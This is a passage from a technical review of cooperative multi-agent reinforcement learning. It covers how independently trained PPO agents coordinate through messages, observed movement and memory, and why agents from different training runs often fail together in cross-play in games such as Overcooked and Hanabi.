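where $C$ depends on the game and the amount of entropy regularisation. Halving the permitted difference therefore takes up to four times as much risk aversion. The agents are no longer fully independent, because the adversary's penalty depends on the real partner's policy.

The cook that waits in Mao and Perrault's experiment may have learned little because its partner was already capable, which weakens the training signal from a team reward. Other explanations are less likely. Moving carries no penalty, so the cook avoids none by waiting. It also can't block its partner's path, because they stand in separate halves of the kitchen. Cooking time isn't the limit, since two pots that each take 20 steps could in theory produce 40 soups in 400 steps.

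An agent can also end up idle beside a partner that doesn't learn. Carroll and colleagues trained a PPO agent first with itself and then increasingly with a fixed model of human play. When the agent played on one side of the Asymmetric Advantages layout, it let the human model do most of the hard work. They attribute this to poor training.

To find out whether a particular partner is underused, a researcher could keep the busy cook's policy fixed and continue training only the other one. If the score rose clearly, the original training had stopped too early or got stuck. If it didn't, the busy cook might be leaving its partner nothing useful to do, and both policies would have to change to raise the score. The researcher could then use a planner that controls both cooks to estimate how much a second cook can add. Carroll and colleagues built one that finds near-optimal joint plans, but it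 was fast enough for only two of their five kitchens.

A separate test can measure the cook's current contribution: replace it with a cook that never moves and count how many deliveries the team loses. The busy cook should first train for a while with a motionless partner, or the loss will also reflect how badly it copes with a new situation. If Mao and Perrault's pair lost close to 2.8 deliveries after that training, the cook they describe as idle would account for about two fifths of the team's output.

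## Foraging and crafting: what a message channel adds

The cooks in Overcooked can see each other and both pots, so they have nearly the same information. The lack of a message channel matters more when each agent sees something its partner needs to know. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues built a foraging game around this situation in *From Grunts to Grammar* (2025) and trained agents on it with and without messages.

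### Two items and one known score each

Two agents stand on a five-by-five grid with two items. Each item has a score, and the agents succeed if both pick up the higher-scoring one in the same step. Each agent knows its own position and sees the three-by-three patch around it, but it can see the score of only one item. By default it can't see its partner, because the partner's cell looks empty. Success gives each agent a reward of 1, plus 0.1 for each unused step of the ten allowed. Failure gives each agent a reward of −1.

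At every step, each agent also sends one of four symbols, which its partner receives on the next step. The symbols have no meaning at first. The agents share no weights, critics or gradients. Each has its own recurrent network, which outputs a move, a symbol and a value prediction. PPO trains the choice of symbol in the same way as the choice of move, using the same advantage but a separate probability ratio for the symbol, with a clip range of 0.1. If a symbol tends to precede successful pick-ups in some situation, the sender becomes more likely to use it there, while its partner separately learns how to respond. After two billion steps, pairs that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7 per cent of episodes.

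A pair that exchanges no information can't get past 50 per cent, even if both agents know where the items are and always arrive together. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The higher an agent's known score, the more likely it is that this item is the better one, so the agent should go to it above some cut-off and to the other item below it. If the two agents' cut-offs are $a$ and $b$, they succeed with probability

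$$(a+b) - \frac{(a+b)^2}{2},$$

which is never more than one half. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, both agents always go to the item whose score agent 1 knows, and it is the better one half the time. With both cut-offs at 0.5, they succeed when one score is high and the other low, but go to different items when both are high or both are low.

A few symbols are enough to remove this limit. If agent 1 reports which quarter of the range its score falls in, and agent 2 replies with its choice, they can pick the right item 94 per cent of the time. If agent 1 sends two symbols, enough to distinguish sixteen ranges, they can do so 98 per cent of the time. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover the items' scores and positions from the agents' symbols more accurately than chance, so the messages contained the missing information.

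They also trained agents without messages, in groups of three that took turns as partners. They tested these agents only on episodes with two high scores, where an agent's own score barely indicates which item to choose.

| Messages | Partner visible | Success rate | Steps per successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 85% | about 6 |
| no | yes | 60% | about 6 |
| no | no | 40% | about 5 |

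The 50 per cent limit applies to these episodes too. Agents with neither messages nor sight of each other fall below it, probably because they can't tell when their partner is ready to pick up the item. Agents that can see each other reach 60 per cent. Seeing the partner solves the timing problem, but better timing alone couldn't raise success above 50 per cent, so these agents must also have learned something about the scores from each other's movements, unless the difference is noise between the three training runs.

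The extra step is worthwhile even if it raises the success rate only slightly. If a pair succeeds 40 per cent of the time in five steps, a sixth step helps once it raises that rate above 42 per cent. Signalling may not be the only reason for the difference in episode length, however. The averages include only successful episodes, and pairs that can't exchange information may succeed mostly when the items are easy to reach.

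The agents' learned behaviour also depended on the room they trained in. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues put a single obstacle in the middle, the success rate with messages fell from 96 to 53 per cent. On a nine-by-nine grid, it fell to 33 per cent. These tests don't separate communication failures from navigation failures.

### When a habit is enough

If both agents see the same two items and only need to choose the same one, they can both learn to take the one on the left, so a message would add nothing.

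Now suppose that an item is at one of $k$ equally likely sites, and only agent 1 sees which. Agent 2 has to leave at once and gets one attempt to meet its partner there. If it goes to site $j$ with probability $q_j$, its chance of choosing the right site is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, q_j = \frac{1}{k}.$$

Training can change each $q_j$, but the probabilities always add up to 1, so the result stays the same however long training lasts. Shared randomness, which solved the XOR game, doesn't help either, because a random number is independent of the item's location. Agent 2 needs a message of $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits or some other evidence of what agent 1 has seen.

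If agent 2 can wait, it may get that evidence by watching its partner move. Suppose meeting earns a reward of 1, each step of waiting reduces the reward by 0.05, and watching eventually reveals the site. Waiting is then worthwhile for up to $(1 - 1/k)/0.05$ steps.

| Sites | Success if agent 2 leaves at once | Message needed | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 bit | 10 steps |
| 4 | 25% | 2 bits | 15 steps |
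| 8 | 12.5% | 3 bits | 17.5 steps |

Missing information does less harm in the object tasks of Bornemann and colleagues, because an agent that doesn't know what its partner has found can keep searching. The agents mostly lose time by duplicating each other's search.

### Watching a partner move

An agent can signal through movement without making extra moves if the useful action is also informative. For example, an agent that walks straight towards an item on the left shows its partner where to go. In other cases, the agent has to make extra moves to signal.

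Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019), in *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three agents at the left ends of three lanes. A target appears at the right end of one lane, and only the middle agent can see which. The agents can see each other but can't change lanes, and every move uses fuel. The middle agent signals with its first two actions:

| Target | First action | Second action |
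|---|---|---|
| Top lane | right | left |
| Middle lane | right | right |
| Bottom lane | right | stay |

If the lanes are ten moves long and all three agents set off at once, they reach the target in 10 steps and use 30 moves. With the signal, they need 11.3 steps and 11 moves on average. The signal is worth using unless saving one step matters more than saving about 14 moves. Zhou and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not train agents on it, so the 60 per cent result in the foraging game is better evidence that independent PPO agents can learn to read each other's movements.

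Agents can coordinate by watching a partner's movement only while the partner is in view. They can get round this by leaving marks in the environment, as ants do with pheromones. In *ForMIC*, Shaw, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) trained foraging agents to do this. This is difficult because agents have to forage well to leave useful marks, but need to read marks to forage well. Shaw and colleagues dealt with this by starting from easier tasks, filtering the agents' actions and adding agents that did not learn.

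### What memory can replace

An agent in an outer lane needs memory to read the signal for the top lane, because the middle agent ends up back where it started. But memory can replace a message only when the agent's earlier observations contain the same information. In the problem with $k$ sites, an agent with perfect memory still succeeds only one time in $k$ if nothing it has observed depends on which site is correct.

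In a second game from Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, two items appear at different times while the agents are held still on opposite sides of the grid. The agents must then collect the items in the order they appeared, but they can exchange messages only from neighbouring cells. Each agent must therefore remember what it saw until it is close enough to pass it on. Agents trained in groups of three succeeded in 97.5 per cent of episodes when playing with members of their own group, and a classifier could use their messages to recover when and where items had appeared.

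Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested memory in a task called Simple Reference, where two agents each have to reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. Independent PPO and a memoryless version of independent Q-learning both ended with lower scores than the centrally trained methods. Adding a recurrent layer to Q-learning allowed it to match them. Memory made up for the lack of centralised training but did not replace communication, because the agents had a message channel throughout. They also shared their weights.

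In the same experiments, MAPPO did equally well with and without memory. But Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that memory raised MAPPO's return by 6.5 in Simple Reference and by 14.8 in a task where a stationary speaker guides a listener through a narrower channel. They also trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios from several benchmark suites, and memory was necessary for high returns in only 43 per cent of them. Many popular tasks therefore don't test how well agents use earlier observations.

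Removing the recurrent layer doesn't always remove memory, since an agent can store information in its own position. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent on a line starts at 0 and has to reach one of four targets, at 11 to 14. A speaker identifies the target with two successive symbols, each A or B. The agent moves to 4 after an A and to 5 after a B. After the second symbol, it moves to 7, 8, 9 or 10, and then four more places to the target. An agent that sees only its position and the latest symbol can follow this rule perfectly.

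### Separate networks that learn what to send

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues treat a message as an action, so each sender can learn from the team reward. A designer could instead give each agent a second network that turns its observation into a message. If this network has separate weights, it doesn't learn anything unless the designer changes its inputs or training signal.

Pina, Artaud and De Silva (2024), in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. Let $\mu_1$ be the weights of agent 1's message network. Agent 1's training loss depends on the messages it receives, not on those it sends, so its derivative with respect to $\mu_1$ is zero. Agent 2's loss does depend on $\mu_1$, but agent 2 updates only its own weights. Sharing a message network between agents avoids this problem because the receiver's loss can then train it.

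They solve this by feeding each agent's message back into its own policy network. The sender's loss then depends on the message, so $\mu_1$ receives a gradient. However, this gradient favours messages that help the sender estimate its own future rewards. Such messages help the receiver only if both agents need similar information, which is more likely when they share a reward.

Pina and colleagues tested the method with deep Q-learning on a small grid where four agents hunt two randomly moving prey. The team earns 20 for a catch, and loses 0.4 for each step and 3 when an agent attempts a catch alone. Agents without messages never solved the task, whether or not they shared weights, while agents with messages achieved positive returns in both cases. Larger networks didn't help agents without messages, so the gain didn't come simply from having more parameters.

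Independent learners failed at this same kind of hunt because of relative overgeneralisation. A message can give a hunter information from its partner's view, so the hunter may learn to attack only when help is near. In the StarCraft battle 3s_vs_5z, by contrast, messages made almost no difference. Agents with separate networks learned to win without them, though more slowly than agents with shared weights.

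### Foraging and warehouses without a channel

Poor results without a channel don't prove that the agents need one. Papoudakis and colleagues provide a check with two environments that have no messages. In level-based foraging, agents and food items have levels, and agents can collect an item together if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A return of 1 means the team has collected all the food. In the warehouse environment, robots that see only the three-by-three area around them carry requested shelves to a goal, and each delivery earns a reward of 1.

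The table gives the best average returns during training, over five seeds, for agents with separate networks. Independent A2C is an actor-critic method like IPPO but without clipping or repeated passes over a batch.

| Task | Agents | IPPO | Independent A2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, both needed for every item, full view | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, view of two squares | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
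| Foraging on a larger grid, full view | 3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The same, view of two squares | 3 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Tiny warehouse | 2 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 17.5 |
| Tiny warehouse | 4 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 38.7 |
| Small warehouse | 4 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 13.8 |

With a restricted view, two IPPO agents' score falls from 1.00 to 0.83. A2C agents with the same view still collect everything, so the missing message channel doesn't explain the drop. Each agent has the information it needs, but the IPPO agents haven't learned to use it.

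The warehouse results are similar. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, MAPPO makes almost three times as many deliveries as IPPO, although its centralised critic gives the policies no extra information during play. Sharing weights raises IPPO's return in the same task from 14.1 to 31.8. Papoudakis and colleagues note that four robots can block each other in the narrow passages, which makes coordination harder to learn from local observations. A message channel might still improve these results, but much of IPPO's deficit comes from how the agents train.

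Some tasks reward agents too rarely for them to learn. When three or more foragers all had to lift every item together, none of the nine algorithms in the study learned the task. A message channel wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the agents would also have had to learn what their messages meant from the same rare rewards.

### Crafting chains and requests for materials

Craftax is a single-player survival game with nine levels, in which the player gathers materials, crafts tools and fights enemies. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, extended it to teams in two versions. In Craftax-MA, all the agents have the same abilities. Craftax-Coop has three agents with different roles:

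| Role | What only this agent can do |
|---|---|
| Miner | make pickaxes, and so obtain stone and ores; place stones and torches |
| Forager | hunt for food, collect water and grow crops |
| Warrior | make stone swords and better ones |

Before the Warrior can make a stone sword, the Miner must make a pickaxe, dig up stone and give the Warrior some. Meanwhile, the Forager must keep them both supplied with food and water. The team shares the reward whenever an agent completes an achievement for the first time in an episode.

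These agents can communicate. An agent that needs a material can broadcast a request, which its teammates see for ten steps, and they can hand over the material from any distance. Each agent also observes its teammates' health and roles. The requests show who needs what, but the agents still have to learn when to make them and whether to respond.

Al Omari and colleagues trained agents using IPPO, MAPPO and PQN, a Q-learning method, for a billion steps with three seeds. PQN trained on the sum of the agents' action values, so its agents were not independent. The final returns were similar. MAPPO learned fastest at first but finished slightly behind the other two. Agents traded most under MAPPO, followed by IPPO and then PQN. The Warrior often made stone swords under MAPPO, less often under IPPO and never under PQN.

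IPPO agents may trade less because their critics receive only local observations. Suppose the Miner gives away a stone, and its critic lowers its prediction from 0.40 to 0.38 because the Miner's inventory has shrunk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the one-step surprise is $-0.024$, so any credit for the gift has to come from later rewards. MAPPO's critic receives global observations, so its prediction can rise as soon as the Warrior has the stone. If it rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the surprise is 0.095 and the gift gets credit immediately.

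More trading didn't lead to higher returns, so trading can't be the main obstacle. In videos of trained agents, most died of hunger or thirst. An extra reward for gaining food and water, with an equal penalty for losing them, noticeably improved MAPPO's returns. Another four billion steps of training added only 2 per cent of the maximum reward, and fewer than 2 per cent of episodes reached the third level. In Craftax-MA, MAPPO's return per agent fell as the team grew, but it fell less when each agent kept its own reward.

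The comparison is weak evidence about separate networks because Al Omari and colleagues don't state whether the IPPO agents shared weights. They used implementations from JaxMARL, a software library. The agents' inputs include their roles, so a single shared network could learn all three.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes ALEM, a successor to Craftax-Coop that adds a channel for general messages. In each episode, ALEM randomly selects which jobs need several agents and whether they must act at the same time or one after another, so the agents can't rely on a fixed habit for each job. Among IPPO, MAPPO and two other methods trained there, the best reached only 18 per cent of the maximum reward on the hardest setting after three billion steps.

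The experiments that removed the channel used language models without further training, and communication contributed more to the models' coordination than memory or reasoning did. These models could already use language. PPO agents have to develop a meaning for each symbol during training, so the same channel could take much longer to become useful to them.

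## Playing with a partner from another training run

Two training runs can solve the same task equally well and still produce agents that fail when paired across runs. In the XOR game, two agents have to pick different jobs. Suppose agent 1 takes job one and agent 2 takes job two in run A, and the reverse happens in run B. Both pairs score 1. If agent 1 from run A replaces agent 1 in run B, it takes the same job as its new partner, and they score 0.

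The two divisions of work are conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate if they know it. Its example is driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid each other without knowing where the others are going.

### Self-play and cross-play

To test how much agents depend on conventions, researchers train the same method several times with different random seeds and then mix agents from different runs. The self-play score is the average for agents that trained together, and the cross-play score is the average for agents from different runs. Let $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$ be the expected return of agent 1 from run $i$ with agent 2 from run $j$. For $S$ runs, the definitions in Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, amount to

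$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2).$$

For the two XOR runs, self-play is the diagonal of this table and cross-play is the rest:

| | Agent 2 from run A | Agent 2 from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 from run A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 from run B | 0 | 1 |

If each division arises in half of all runs, two runs agree half the time, so the expected cross-play score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. Two untrained agents that choose at random get the same average, but a particular pair of trained agents either always succeeds or always fails.

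Cross-play scores improve if training favours one convention. If nine runs in ten settle on the same division, the expected score is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Results from a small number of runs can also be misleading. With four runs and two equally likely divisions, the measured cross-play score can be 0.33, 0.5 or 1, depending on how the runs split.

Another research group would write its own code as well as use a different seed, so Wolski and colleagues tested whether implementation differences affect cross-play in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They trained agents using IPPO with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, and varied details such as the network type and the discount factor. Agents scored 4.89 in cross-play within one implementation and 4.85 across implementations, so changing only the seed was a fair test in this case.

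### How far scores fall

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both measured cross-play for IPPO in the original Overcooked kitchens. Each used ten runs, and the agents within a run were copies of one network.

| Kitchen | Self-play, Gessler and colleagues | Cross-play | Self-play, Kang and colleagues | Cross-play |
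|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 253 | 187 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 287 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 158 | 32 |

The two papers report similar self-play scores in three of the four kitchens but very different cross-play scores. In Forced Coordination, both sets of agents score about 200 with the partners they trained with, but with partners from other training runs one set scores 138 and the other only 10. A self-play score is therefore a poor predictor of how well agents will do with a new partner.

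Kang and colleagues also tested four agents that start in the middle of a small grid and have to cover four goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. IPPO scored 990 in self-play, the equivalent of covering all four goals for 99 of the 100 steps, but 77 in cross-play. Clashes over goals can't easily explain a score this low, because even if two agents kept blocking each other on the way to one goal, the other two could still cover theirs and earn about 200. The partners probably also failed because they were in situations that never came up in training.

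The largest relative losses are in Hanabi, where players learn about their own cards from other players' hints. Convention determines what a hint implies beyond its literal meaning. The table shows scores from Forkel and colleagues, out of a maximum of 25. They used standard IPPO, in which agents usually share weights, and drew each player in a cross-play team from a different training run.

| Players | Self-play, usual entropy bonus | Cross-play | Self-play, high entropy bonus | Cross-play |
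|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Four players from different runs score almost nothing together when trained with the usual entropy bonus weight of 0.01. Raising the weight to 0.05, or 0.08 for five players, nearly removes the gap between their scores and self-play scores, which drop only slightly. The agents trained with this extra randomness but always took their most probable action in the tests.

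A high entropy bonus works only if the task has a good solution that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, and XOR has no such solution. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues found that the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents could no longer learn the game properly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports a similar problem in a harder version of Overcooked, where cross-play scores caught up only after self-play scores had fallen substantially.

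### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

Two small games show that a low cross-play score can have different causes. In the first, which Forkel and colleagues use as an example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send "on" or "off" without losing points, but either signal could stand for either animal. Pairs that trained together score 10, while pairs with opposite codes score $-10$. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which results in a score of 7 with any partner who understands the game.

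In the second game, from Gessler and colleagues, Alice presses one of several buttons and a numbered bulb lights up. The bulb's number is always even for a cat and odd for a dog, so Bob doesn't need to know which button Alice prefers. Agents trained in pairs with Q-learning still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the few bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob that trained with a randomly acting Alice scored perfectly with every partner.

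Gessler and colleagues argue that agents in Overcooked can mostly cooperate with partners from other runs, and that much of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores arises because they have never practised in the situations those partners create. They played agents from different runs together, saved situations from those games and used them as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, although the saved situations did pass some information between runs. Cross-play scores rose from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit.

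The same remedy, training from the saved situations, did little in new kitchens where one cook sees the recipe and the other has to cook it. A wrong dish loses 20 points. Trained pairs invented signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. In one of these kitchens, IPPO scored 145 in self-play and $-81$ in cross-play. The remedy raised the cross-play score only to $-55$, because a cook doesn't learn what a stranger's signal means from more practice.

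These gaps can be avoided. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as computer programs and improve them by running test games. The programs played only with themselves during development, but the models were told to write policies that would work with independently written partners. In a nine-card version of Yokai, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 7.5 and 1.6 for IPPO. The models could reason about what an unfamiliar partner would do, whereas the IPPO agents were rewarded only for how well they played with their training partners.

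### Agents that ignore what they see

An agent can also do well with a familiar partner while ignoring it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that popular methods often succeed through simple conventions of this kind, not by working out the hidden state of the world or what other agents will do. Their experiments used IPPO with separate networks.

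In Tessera and colleagues' Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action at every step and predict the other three agents' actions. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are right. Each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, which should help it predict their next ones. The researchers also trained "blind" agents that received no observations.

| Agents | With the original team | With two agents replaced |
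|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the team could settle on a fixed pattern of actions. The replacements followed simple cycles that started at a random point in each episode. An agent that predicted its remaining teammate correctly but guessed among four actions for each of the two newcomers would get half its predictions right. Scores after the replacement are close to that level, so the agents that could see the newcomers seem to have made little use of what they saw.

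When Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside the cycling partners from the start, those with memory learned to identify and predict the cycles. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks could therefore learn more than a convention, and the original agents relied on one because the task allowed it.

Conventions are unusually easy to form in this game because the actions have no purpose except to be predictable. In Hanabi, the same paper found that agents' actions depended strongly on their observations, yet IPPO has its worst cross-play results there. Having to use observations prevents agents from following routines that ignore them, but it doesn't make independently trained agents compatible, because they can still interpret what they observe using conventions specific to their own training run.

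### Drones and observers

Independent PPO agents sometimes do as well with unfamiliar teammates as with the ones they trained with. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb trained two drones and two observers, each with its own networks and reward, to catch moving targets. The drones recharge by catching targets. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too.

LeRoy and Kolb replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode with an agent trained by a form of deep Q-learning. The mixed team averaged 129, with a standard deviation of 154, while the original team averaged 125, with a standard deviation of 142. With 100 episodes in each condition, the difference between the averages would be uncertain by about 40 points in either direction. Three of the four agents also still had familiar teammates. The result is good evidence against a collapse like the one in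 Hanabi, but a moderate drop could go unnoticed.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO agents generalise because their teammates keep changing during training, which stops the agents from relying on one fixed pattern of behaviour. This explanation can't be sufficient, since partners also changed throughout training in Hanabi and Overcooked.

A better explanation may be that the drones and observers have fixed and visibly different roles. Four identical agents can divide four jobs in 24 ways. If the team has two drones and two observers, and each type is suited to only two of the jobs, $2! \times 2! = 4$ ways remain. With one drone, one observer, and one job suited to each, there is only one way. A newcomer's type also indicates what it can do, so its teammates don't need information about its training run.

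Agents with fixed roles can still need shared conventions. In Forced Coordination, the layout decides which cook supplies ingredients and which one cooks, but Kang and colleagues still measured a drop from 200 to 10. The cooks have to use the same counters and be ready at the right time. The drones don't need to agree on anything similar, because a target automatically becomes visible to them once an observer has spotted it.

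Roads may reduce the number of conventions in a similar way, since lanes already determine many of the choices that drivers would otherwise have to settle by convention. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five training runs did about as well in cross-play as in self-play.

### Reading a partner's ability from memory

An agent could cope with unfamiliar partners by learning about them during play. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether PPO produces this ability without any special training signal. Each learner was trained separately, with partners whose policies were fixed.

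The learner controlled a cook using a recurrent network. Its partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The learner couldn't see these speeds directly, but it could use an extra action to tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. It was rewarded only for delivering soup and, early in training, for some intermediate steps.

To find out what the learner's memory contained, Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded the activity of its recurrent layer and trained a linear probe, a separate and very simple model, to identify the partner's speed from it. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but it became more accurate as the learner spent time with its partner.

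The probe was most accurate when the learner had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs. When the learner had trained with varied partners but couldn't assign their jobs, the probe was less accurate than when the learner had trained with only one partner. Knowing a partner's speed is less useful to an agent that can't act on it. Faster learners also tended to settle on a policy that ignored their partner's abilities.

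A probe can show that information is present in memory, but it doesn't show that the agent uses it. The learner gave partners more of the work they were faster at, which is evidence that it did use the information. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the learner changed which job it assigned.

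Some learners could sense only their own position, direction and held item. After training with partners of varied competence, they delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners. Learners that had trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and learners without memory delivered 1.08. An agent can therefore learn something about its partner from how the work progresses, even without seeing the partner.

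### Agents that only ever meet one partner

Two networks that always train together lack this variety. Each can store its partner's behavior in its weights because it doesn't have to identify its partner at the start of an episode. The partner changes during training, but its old versions don't come back, and PPO learns only from recent experience. As a result, little in training keeps the network compatible with any version except the latest.

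Training with varied partners can greatly improve cross-play scores. Kang and colleagues trained IPPO learners partly with copies of themselves and partly with partners penalised for approaching certain states, which forced those partners to find other ways of doing the task. Cross-play scores rose from 10 to 160 in Forced Coordination and from 77 to 957 in the task with four goals. In Counter Circuit, the score fell from 168 to 38 when they removed the penalised partners.

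Whether an agent needs to model its partner depends on the task. In the search for the right pair among 36, two agents that each search in their own random order need 12.5 rounds on average, whether or not they trained together. If every run instead learns the same list, with one agent starting at the top and the other at the bottom, but which agent starts at which end varies between runs, partners from the same run need 9.5 rounds on average. Partners from different runs start at the same end half the time and need an average of 18.5 rounds in those cases, which raises their overall average to 14.

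Bornemann and colleagues could use this difference to study their object-task agents by swapping partners between two separately trained pairs. If the new pairs were clearly slower, the original pairs probably relied on learned conventions or familiar situations. If the new pairs were equally fast, the agents more likely relied on their own search skills or an ability to adjust to any partner.
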